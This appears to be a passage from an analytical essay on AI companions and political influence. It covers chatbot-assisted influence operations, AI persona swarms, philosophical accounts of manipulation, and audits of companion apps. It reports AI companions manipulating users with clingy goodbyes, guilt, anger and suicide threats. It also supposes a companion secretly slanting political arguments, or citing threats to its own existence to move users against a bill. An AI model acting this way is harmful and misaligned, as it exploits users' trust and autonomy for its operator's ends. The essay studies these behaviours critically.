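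On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes how a marketing firm, acting for the Israeli government, invented an American think tank called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. Over 100 reports appeared under the institute's name in just over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

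An outsider who plants material this way has less control than an owner, because the outsider can't choose which users hear a claim or when a companion raises it. But the same material can reach users of several companies' chatbots at once.

A shared slant can also make a group a worse judge of facts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, point out that a crowd's average judgment can beat an expert's only if its members judge independently. If *n* people make estimates whose errors have standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two people correlate at ρ, the standard deviation of the error in their average is

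σ × √(1/*n* + ρ(1 − 1/*n*)).

Suppose 1,000 tenants estimate how much the law would change rents, and their errors have a standard deviation (σ) of 20 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average estimate is typically off by about 0.6 points. If a common source of information gives the errors a correlation of 0.1, the average is typically off by about 6.4 points, and asking more tenants hardly helps. A slanted companion could be such a source, as could a newspaper they all read.

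### Whether private conversations can create a shared view

The main objection to this route is that private conversations do not create shared belief. People act together when they know that others agree with them. If 250 members of the tenants' group had each turned against the law after talking to a companion, none of them would know that the others had too, and the group might go on supporting the law. The economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many people had opposed their governments for years but hidden it from one another.

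But voters in a secret ballot don't need to know what others think. In October 2024, Moldovans voted to write the goal of joining the European Union into their constitution, by a margin of fewer than 11,000 votes out of nearly 1.5 million. The result would have been different if about 5,500 people, less than 0.4% of voters, had switched from yes to no. The shift of one percentage point estimated in the eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion would have been enough if it had applied to every voter, but not if only a quarter of them had used the service.

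The objection therefore applies to capture but not to small shifts in close votes. An operator could also try to get around it by having the companion misreport what other people think. If it told Maya that most tenants it talked to no longer supported the law, she would have no way to check, and she might keep quiet at the group's next meeting. Published polls and election results could then reveal the private shift in opinion, and people might start to treat the new view as normal.

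### Fake members and the appearance of agreement

Members of an online group see only the opinions of those who post. Suppose that 40 of the 400 tenants post regularly, 24 for the law and 16 against. If someone adds ten fake tenants who regularly post against it, the active members will appear to oppose the law 26 to 24, even though the fake accounts make up only about 2% of the group.

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants gave the same wrong answer as the actors about a third of the time, although people who answered alone almost never made a mistake.

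Experiments on whether people conform to machines have had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) reviews one version of Asch's experiment in which people did not conform significantly to robots that only stated their answers, and another in which they did. In a separate study, children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist.

Sasaki and Inaba's experiment tested whether people are easier to persuade when they see someone else being persuaded. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and divided them into four groups of 120. In every group, an AI speaker tried to persuade each participant to eat more regular or balanced meals. In one group, each participant talked to the speaker alone. In the other three, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and began by raising doubts.

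In two of these groups, Yuu came to agree with the speaker on the third of five turns, and in the other group Yuu never agreed. Participants found the speaker more persuasive, and changed their own attitudes more, when Yuu accepted the advice than when Yuu did not. Their own acceptance rose on the turn when Yuu accepted it. Attitudes changed most when participants had first had a short, friendly chat with Yuu about another topic, such as exercise or sleep.

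The interface introduced Yuu as a "dialogue agent", so the effect did not depend on passing the AI off as a person. The effect may not be pure conformity, because a listener who keeps objecting also supplies reasons to object, and participants may have responded to those reasons. Most people already believe that they should eat well, so the experiment is weak evidence about political opinions. Still, it suggests that a companion could influence someone without arguing for anything. It could read the news with Maya, share her doubts about the landlords' case, and then say that one of their points had persuaded it.

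Adding more voices can backfire. In one experiment that Sasaki and Inaba review, people who faced a larger number of one-sided persuaders felt more alienated, and fewer of them agreed. A convincing crowd would probably need members who seemed to disagree and then change their minds.

Planted members can change a group's habits if there are enough of them. In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues had groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name for a face in a photograph, then had planted members push for a different name. The groups tended to switch once the planted members made up about a quarter of the total, while smaller minorities usually failed. By that standard, the ten fake tenants among 50 active accounts would fall short. Tenants also have more reason to resist than people naming a face, because their decision could cost them money.

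In 2025, moderators of the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people invite others to challenge their opinions, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments there. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did. They decided not to publish the paper after an outcry. The experiment suggests that AI personas can pass unnoticed in an active community. However, the researchers did not test whether such personas could create a false consensus, and people who invite challenges to their opinions may be easier to persuade than others.

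### What a swarm of AI agents might add

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could make fake membership far more effective. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, can work across platforms, and need little human supervision.

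In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran fake American accounts on Twitter. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this shows the limits of relying on human labour, which is expensive, slow, and hard to adjust. A swarm of AI agents could run thousands of personas day and night, map a community's social network, test many versions of a message and keep the ones that worked. It could also avoid detectors that look for accounts that behave too much alike.

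Some of these steps have already happened, while others are predictions:

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI writes persuasive messages cheaply | Observed in experiments |
| AI personas pass as members of a real community | Observed on a small scale on Reddit |
| One operator runs thousands of personas that remember, adapt and coordinate with little supervision | Predicted from advances in AI agents |
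| Members mistake the personas for independent people and move towards their view | Predicted, with some support from conformity experiments |
| Communities change their norms, or lose trust in courts and elections | Predicted |
| Propaganda sites shape what chatbots say | Observed when chatbots search the web, less certain for the data that companies train them on |

Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms to democracy as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms choose what to promote and remove. They also mention trends that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities and relying more on verified news outlets.

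A swarm could do harm without persuading anyone. It could harass a journalist or a dissident until they stopped posting, and removing their voice would change what a group appeared to think. It could also make people suspect that everyone online is fake. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators might even welcome exposure because it would spread this suspicion.

Some organisations appear to be building tools of this kind. Leaked documents suggest that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, has used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). But the argument depends on whether a shortage of labour held earlier campaigns back. If they failed because hardly anyone paid attention to them, a swarm that writes a thousand times as much might do little better.

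### What known campaigns have used AI for

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from OpenAI, which bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert campaigns and publishes what it finds. The table covers the main political operations in four of its 2026 reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October).

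| Operation and apparent origin | What the operators used ChatGPT for | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Rybar network, Russia | Social media posts in several languages, sales pitches for campaigns in Africa | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts written from one prompt |
| Invented academic, Russia | Articles and posts about African politics | About 50 articles online, but little attention on social media |
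| "Cyber special operations", China | Editing reports on campaigns against dissidents and foreign politicians | Over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got more than 300 shares or comments |
| Data centre and tariff campaigns, China | Comments and cartoons from fake Americans and others | Little or no engagement for most posts |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Few views for most posts, 10,000 to 20,000 followers for typical Telegram channels |
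| Social Research Center, Russia | Internal reports, fake leaked documents, scripts for audio recordings | False claims that led to fact-checks and official denials |
| Seven invented journalists, Iran | Improving articles, pitching them to editors, writing comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, few reactions on social media |

The figures for the "cyber special operations" come from a user's own status reports, which OpenAI could only partly confirm. That user also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the operators seem to have gone ahead without its help. OpenAI found YouTube videos from the campaign that had single-digit views.

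In most of these operations, AI saved staff some work but did not run anything by itself. The Russians behind the Social Research Center used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the site also listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

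The Rybar posts are the best evidence on whether labour or attention is the obstacle. An operator had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The account with the most-viewed post had more than 600,000 followers, while the one with the least-viewed post had 827. The posts differed somewhat, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the gap in views is so large that audience size almost certainly mattered more than the writing.

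Being able to generate text easily does not win fake personas an audience, which counts against the more alarming predictions about swarms of them. Most of their operators never managed to build a regular audience. Companions look more worrying by comparison, because a company that buys a companion service gets an audience that already returns every day.

### The gap between reach and effect

OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which its investigator Ben Nimmo devised before joining the company. The scale runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform and in one community, to 6, for campaigns that lead to a policy response or a call for violence. Category 4 means a campaign has reached mainstream media.

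CyberScoop reports that the two Chinese campaigns about data centres and tariffs were rated in Categories 1 and 2. It adds that OpenAI is not neutral, because it has sought money to build data centres. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the low end of Category 3 and the invented academic at the low end of Category 4. Bot Mutiny reports that the Social Research Center reached Category 5, the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level.

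These ratings measure how far a campaign's content has spread. They do not show whether anyone believed it, and even the spread can be hard to judge. OpenAI originally placed an operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have formed partnerships with British websites. Later research by VIGINUM, a French government agency, and others found that the partnerships were probably fictional.

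In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, Renée DiResta (2026), who studies online propaganda, makes the same distinction between output and effect. She reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used it to write articles in bulk. AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but it is still unclear whether these campaigns change public opinion.

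A campaign may aim to change what people talk about rather than their opinions. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interview two Clemson University researchers about the Russian campaign Storm-1516. The researchers' team tracked its invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches to measure whether the campaign changed what people talked about. A companion could also influence what people talk about. If it kept asking Maya about crime in her area and never mentioned the rent law, she might take different concerns to her tenants' group even though her opinions hadn't changed.

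### Relationships with targets

The operators in these reports mostly broadcast to strangers. When they tried to build relationships, they usually chose people who could give them access or credibility. The Social Research Center hired people in Latin America who seem to have done honest research without knowing they were working for Russians. The invented Iranian journalists approached editors. One of the Chinese campaigns messaged a YouTuber using personas of immigrants, students and mothers living in the United States.

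Another group of users, probably in China, used ChatGPT to draft flattering emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to give paid advice. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone replied. These approaches had a practical purpose, since an editor can put an article in front of many readers and an official may know something useful. The operators had little reason to spend months befriending an ordinary voter.

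None of the operations in the four reports used a companion product. The closest was a romance scam run from Cambodia, which OpenAI describes in its February report. The scammers advertised an exclusive dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to Telegram. There, staff used ChatGPT and automated messages to win the men's trust, then pressed them to pay for a series of "missions".

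OpenAI thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but that estimate relies on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. The case shows that criminals already combine AI flirtation with human sales staff. Since the victims had come for a dating service and the scammers only wanted money, it does not show that a companion can use an existing bond for political ends.

OpenAI's reports would also be unlikely to reveal a companion company's abuse of its own service. OpenAI can look for suspicious accounts on ChatGPT and then search for the same text on public websites. A companion company that ran its own model could slant private conversations without using ChatGPT accounts or posting any text publicly.

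### When attached users organise

People who are attached to an AI can also act as a group without any fake members. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users who valued GPT-4o's warmth or thought of it as a friend protested under the slogan "Keep4o". Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

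The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign was still going eight months later. OpenAI was about to withdraw the earliest version of GPT-4o from its service for developers, and users filled a Reddit question session with its chief executive, Sam Altman, with requests to bring the model back. On 7 October, a supporter called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it. BlueBeba did not ask for the training data or methods, and compared the proposal to asking for the finished dish but not the recipe.

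There is no sign that anyone directed the campaign. Supporters wrote their own proposals, and the operator had no obvious reason to organise a protest against its own decision. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the 2025 protest and found that some writers had lost a tool they used for work and others had lost a companion. Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned individual complaints into a collective protest.

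Chatbots may have encouraged some activism that no person planned. Adele Lopez's 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes cases in which chatbots, often GPT-4o, encouraged users to post AI-written manifestos and defend the rights of AI systems. The cases came from public posts, so they do not show how common this was or how far users had led the chatbots towards such ideas.

Users also organise over features they find practical, so protest alone does not prove attachment. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), a petition against another planned retirement, stresses work, education and accessibility, and asks OpenAI to keep the old voices alongside the new ones.

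The GPT-4o campaign showed that attached users can find one another, agree on a demand and keep pressing it for more than a year. It delayed the model's retirement by about six months. It was not group capture, because nobody is known to have gained control over what the supporters believed or did. But an operator that wanted to use such a group would only have to suggest a target other than itself, since the feelings and the real members would already be there.

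TikTok tried something similar in March 2024, when Congress was considering a bill to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The company showed users a message urging them to call their representatives and helped them find the number. Callers flooded congressional offices, some of them apparently teenagers. Several lawmakers took this as proof that the app had too much influence. Six days later, the House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65.

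A companion company facing a hostile bill could make the same request less conspicuously. Each companion could tell its user, in its own manner, that the law might force it to change or disappear. The company could spread the calls over several weeks and limit the message to users who had already shown sympathy, since such people were the most likely to act in the petition experiments. The callers would be real people expressing a sincere wish, so a lawmaker's staff would struggle to tell the campaign from a spontaneous one.

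## Telling support from manipulation

A companion company that asked its users to call Congress could do so openly and say only true things. People would still disagree about whether it was manipulating them. Supportive companions influence their users too, so anyone who wants to restrain harmful influence without banning help has to say how the two differ. Suppose that Maya's companion does five things:

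- It urges her to take her prescribed tablets and says it will be upset if she doesn't.
- It argues her out of a conspiracy theory with true evidence.
- When she says goodnight, it tells her it will be lonely.
- On its operator's secret instructions, it gives her true arguments against the rent law and none in favour.
- Because she asked it to, it pushes her to stop smoking.

Most people would probably object to the one-sided arguments and the line about loneliness, and accept most of the rest. It is surprisingly hard to define manipulation in a way that explains why.

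### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes several rival accounts and serious objections to each.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. A companion with a secret political instruction fits this definition well.

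Some manipulation is obvious, however. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows the example of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that a person who recognises a guilt trip either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or has acted on a bad reason. That reply is less convincing for another of Klenk's examples, a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works, yet begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

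Klenk also objects that, on this account, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation as soon as the customer notices it, even though the salesman has done nothing different. A government that accepted the account might teach people to spot tricks but take no action against the companies that use them.

A second account holds that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Taken literally, this definition excludes guilt trips and most other everyday tactics, because the target still thinks about what to do. If "bypassing reason" covers any influence that isn't rational, the definition is too broad. It would count graphic warnings about smoking and dressing smartly for an interview as manipulation, to use two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

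*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives the strongest counterexample. Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, they give you sensible advice and make true claims you can easily check, so that you will trust them. But they have to leave the country before they can tell the lie. You had good reasons for everything you came to believe, but if you later read their diary, you could fairly conclude they had been manipulating you. An AI companion could prepare a user in the same way for years, and someone reading its messages would find no bad arguments.

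Robert Noggle proposed a third account in 1996, on which a manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of three ideals: true beliefs, attention to what matters for the choice, and emotions that suit the situation. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, another paper by Klenk, calls this the most influential account and says it avoids the counterexamples to its rivals, but argues that it fails too. Noggle has since defended a "Mistake Account" in the book *Manipulation* (2025).

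Nagging is a difficult case for Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation. A teenager who asks for a phone forty times need not give the parent any false belief or misplaced emotion, and the parent may buy the phone to stop the requests. Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals count. If the manipulator's own ideals count, an operator who sincerely believed that panic about a law was justified could spread that panic without being manipulative.

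The fourth account defines manipulation as exploiting a person's weakness against their interests. It combines two ideas that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses separately. Joel Rudinow's definition includes playing on a supposed weakness, and Anne Barnhill's requires an effect that is typically or probably against the person's self-interest. The combined account is attractive to anyone writing rules because it focuses on harm.

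But people can manipulate others for their own good. In one of Gorin's examples, a doctor treats a severely depressed patient who is struggling to make a decision that agrees with her own considered judgment. The doctor describes the odds in whichever way will lead her to that decision, relying on people's tendency to react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates the patient but does nothing wrong. Someone who uses "manipulation" only as a criticism would deny that the doctor manipulates her. Cohen (2025) broadly agrees with Gorin, arguing that manipulation is often morally bad but not inherently so.

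Klenk offers a different definition, which suits companions better than most. On this view, manipulators choose a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons they have for doing what the manipulator wants. An operator that trained a companion only to keep people talking would fit this description, since the training would reward whatever worked, whether a good reason or a guilt trip. The definition also covers parents who trick a toddler into putting on a coat, and Klenk accepts that such influence is often permissible.

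### The accounts applied to Maya's companion

The table shows whether each of the four main accounts would classify the companion's behaviour as manipulation.

| What the companion does | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Faulty attitudes | Exploiting a weakness at her expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges her to take her tablets and says it will be upset if she doesn't | No | Partly | Yes, if she feels guilty towards it | No |
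| Argues against a conspiracy theory with true evidence | No | No | No | No |
| Says it will be lonely when she leaves | Only if its purpose is hidden | Partly | Yes | Yes, if she stays up too late |
| Gives only true arguments for its operator's side | Yes | No | Yes, if she gets a lopsided picture | Depends on how the law would affect her |
| Pushes her to stop smoking, as she asked | No | Only if it nags or shocks her | No, unless it exaggerates | No |

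The accounts agree only about the conspiracy theory, and even there their judgment depends on the operator's plans. If the operator wanted Maya to trust the companion so that it could mislead her later, the case would resemble Gorin's story of the planned lie. The companion's success wouldn't show whether it had supported or manipulated her either, because Costello and colleagues found that AI could promote conspiracy theories about as effectively as it could argue against them.

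The example of the tablets resembles a case from medical ethics that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The ethicists who devised the case call this manipulation even though the patient needs the drug. Maya's companion could avoid manipulation by giving the medical reasons and leaving out its feelings.

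The line about loneliness appeals to Maya's pity for something that may feel nothing. Nobody has shown that AI companions get lonely, and a model trained on human conversation could produce the sentence whether or not it felt lonely.

The arguments about the rent law are harder to judge. A landlords' lawyer could make the same arguments at a public meeting without manipulating anyone, because the audience would know whom the lawyer represented. Maya thinks her companion is advising her, so she has no reason to look for the other side's case. Checking the companion's claims for accuracy would not reveal this problem.

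The smoking case shows that an obedient companion isn't always supportive. Knox and colleagues distinguish between serving what a person wants now and what they want to want, as in handing a cigarette to someone who also wishes to quit. Maya's request permits her companion to argue with her when she wants to smoke, but not to lie about the state of her lungs.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

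*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user tries to leave. It first checks whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three sets of real conversations, 11% to 23% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers judged whether each of the 1,200 replies, 200 from each app, was manipulative. Their categories included complaining that the user was leaving too soon, claiming to need the user, hinting at something interesting to come, and describing the companion physically holding the user back.

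PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The average for these five apps was 37.4%, or 31% with the sixth app, Flourish, included. Flourish focuses on wellbeing and gave no manipulative replies, so companies can evidently build a companion that doesn't manipulate users when they say goodbye.

The audit doesn't show that the other companies planned these replies. A model trained on romantic fiction might produce clingy goodbyes without anyone asking for them, and users write many of Character.AI's characters. But a company can test for such replies as easily as the researchers did, so one that leaves them in place is at least careless in Klenk's sense.

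De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 US adults chat with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes. Each participant then had to send a goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a user's goodbye and an imaginary app's reply, then rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results of both experiments.

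| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average further stay (seconds) | Further messages | Inclination to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
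| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye, but participants probably spent much of the extra time saying goodbye again. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants had written back. In these, 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Participants also hadn't chosen when to leave, because the researchers told them to say goodbye.

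The hint about one more thing worked best, apparently because it made people curious. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed after any of the replies. Angry participants tended to send more messages, often to tell Jessie off, but did not stay longer. Unlike the plain goodbye, the hint left the conversation open, and no group received a harmless unfinished remark for comparison. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect came from manipulation rather than ordinary curiosity.

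In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It evidently didn't need a bond to work, although such short conversations can't show what a bond formed over several months would add.

People resented the needy and coercive replies. On Reddit, one participant called Jessie "possessive and clingy", and others compared the replies to toxic relationships. People also rated the hint as more manipulative than the plain goodbye, but it left them no more inclined to stop using the app. If real customers react the same way, they will tolerate the hint, which keeps them longest, while punishing the clumsiest tactics.

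### Exploiting the wish to look after a relationship

Each of those replies lasted a moment, but a companion can also keep giving its user things to take care of for months. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, September 2026) reports on interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The researchers define "relationship-based deceptive patterns" as interface designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that people serve the product's interests over their own.

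One woman told her companion every morning that she loved it, and it kept asking whether she really did. When a student mentioned being tired of studying, his companion said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He began asking it what was wrong. Another woman's AI boyfriend would act angry and block her. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay to continue. The worst case was a companion that threatened suicide when a user tried to break up with it.

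Chen and Hiniker trace the pattern to older products, such as pop-ups that make people feel bad for declining an offer and cartoon characters that pressure children in apps. A companion can make this pressure more personal because it remembers the user and can respond to each reassurance.

These cases do not fit the idea of exploiting a weakness well, because wanting to comfort someone who seems hurt, or to make up after a quarrel, is a good trait that people need in their other relationships. The companion directs this trait towards itself, although as far as anyone knows it gets no comfort from the user's effort, while the company gets the user's time and sometimes money.

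The interviews show that such behaviour occurs across many products, including general chatbots. They don't show how common it is, because some participants had posted publicly about their relationships and all chose which chats to share. The researchers also didn't examine the companies, so their conclusion that the companions "are designed to" hold on to users is an inference. A user had created the companion that threatened suicide and based it on a book character who had a mental illness. The operator may not have intended the threat, but could have blocked it.

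### Four tests for supportive influence

Each definition has at least one counterexample, but a designer can still use the cases above to ask four useful questions about a companion's behaviour: whether the user knows about the influence, whose goal it serves, whether the user would still approve after learning everything about it, and how easily the user can leave.

Disclosure would expose the secret instruction about the rent law. It is also the easiest requirement to state, since the operator only has to say who is trying to influence Maya and towards what. It does nothing about open emotional pressure, such as the line about loneliness, which Maya can already see. Even where disclosure applies, it may not change much. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, warnings and "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on what people chose.

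Asking whose goal the influence serves works better for cases involving loneliness or quarrels that lead to a payment page. But motives can be mixed, as when a companion cheers Maya up after a bad day, which helps her and also keeps her subscribing. One way to address this is to ask whether the companion would have said the same thing if the operator had nothing to gain. Knox and colleagues similarly measure harm partly against what a more responsibly designed companion would have done. The goal also has to be one that Maya recognises as hers. Otherwise an operator who sincerely believed that the rent law would hurt tenants could claim to be campaigning on her behalf.

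Suppose next that Maya read the companion's instructions and learned why it had said what it did. She would probably still be glad about the smoking and the conspiracy theory, and angry about the rent law. The test has to be whether she approves, rather than whether the influence would still work, because some influence keeps working on people who dislike it. Klenk's marketing expert fully understood the advertisements and still felt their effect. People can also approve too easily when little is at stake. In the e-book experiment, learning which books were sponsored made people only slightly less likely to keep the one they had chosen.

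Ease of leaving covers ending a conversation, cancelling a subscription and ending the relationship. Outsiders can check much of this by saying goodbye and recording what happens. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully and match the user's level of intimacy without always trying to raise it. Knox and colleagues suggest that parting might be less distressing if companions had a story like that of Tamagotchis, digital pets that could grow up, find a partner and depart without dying. But a companion that is always easy to leave could still regularly slant the news it gives users.

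The tests sometimes conflict. At ten in the evening, Maya wants a cigarette and tells her companion to drop the subject. Her goal of quitting is a reason for it to continue, but her freedom to leave is a reason to stop. She could settle this in advance with a rule that the companion always stops for the night when she asks, but that cancelling the whole arrangement only takes effect the next morning. The conflict is harder when a user's goodbye suggests that they might hurt themselves. A caring companion should then try to keep them talking long enough to direct them to help, even though it shouldn't ordinarily prolong a conversation after a goodbye.

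Passing one test should not excuse failing another. If a company openly announced that its companions would plead with users who try to leave, the announcement would not make the pleading any kinder.

### When the companion has shaped what the user wants

A company that asks its users to protect their companions from a bill that threatens them might pass all four tests. It could explain who is asking and why, the users might share its goal, they might approve after learning everything, and they could leave at any time. Yet they might share the goal only because the company had spent months making them attached to their companions.

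The most serious weakness in the tests is that the ones about goals and approval depend on what users want, which a companion can change. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with relationship-seeking AI made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed had come to think that her companion might need company more than she did. Another told hers that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do", and she began to trust it more and ask for its judgment more often. Either woman might approve of her companion's instructions even after reading all of them.

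An operator could hold the companion to the aims a user stated at the start, before it had any influence on them. That protects people from drifting into something they never wanted, but it also treats every change of mind as suspect. Someone who signed up for entertainment may later have a good reason to want help with grief. Asking users about their aims again after two weeks away from the companion would give them some distance from it, though people who had become dependent might want it most at that point.

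Comparing groups is more reliable. An operator could repeat Kirk and colleagues' comparison of warmer and cooler companions on its own users. Their trial found, roughly, that the warmer companion made people want more of it without making them better off. If the operator finds the same, its warmer companion is probably creating the desire it satisfies. But the comparison measures only an average effect, so Maya can't learn from it whether she would have wanted to keep talking anyway.

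Friends, teachers and books also shape what people want, and we don't generally call that manipulation. But Maya's friends disagree with one another, and some will tell her if they think another is a bad influence. A companion that encourages her to keep seeing them leaves her with people who can question its advice, but if it tells her they don't really understand her, as some of the companions in the interviews did, it weakens her best check on whether her wishes are still her own.

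## Product safeguards and outside audits

The operator of Maya's companion can change it overnight, so it could pass every test for supportive influence today and fail them next week. The premise of weak safeguards is that nothing now in place would prevent such a change or quickly reveal it. Laws aside, whether this is true depends on how companies design their products, what outsiders can check and how well users resist influence. Companies can remove the safeguards they install, so product design protects users from careless operators much better than from dishonest ones.

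### Limits on relationship-seeking behaviour

A developer can train a companion not to claim feelings or plead for attention, or can steer its internal calculations, as Kirk and colleagues did. Their trial suggests that such limits would weaken attachment without preventing it, and would not leave users worse off. The limits may also cost companies less than they fear, since the extra appeal of the warmer models mostly faded within a month.

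OpenAI sets limits on companion-like behavior in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. For users who seem to be under 18, OpenAI also trains it to avoid romantic roleplay and to avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships.

OpenAI began publishing results on emotional reliance in October 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's default model. It used a language model to check whether replies in test conversations broke its policies on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the update cut the share of rule-breaking replies by 65% to 80%, depending on whether the topic was emotional reliance, suicide and self-harm, or psychosis or mania. In tests of behaviour towards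 teenagers, GPT-6 Astra scored better on emotional reliance than its predecessor.

OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests, and the results describe ChatGPT's replies, not whether users came to rely on it less. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites the company's estimate that 0.15% of users have conversations that indicate heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the share was still 0.15% then, that would be about 1.35 million people.

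### Reminders, breaks and clean exits

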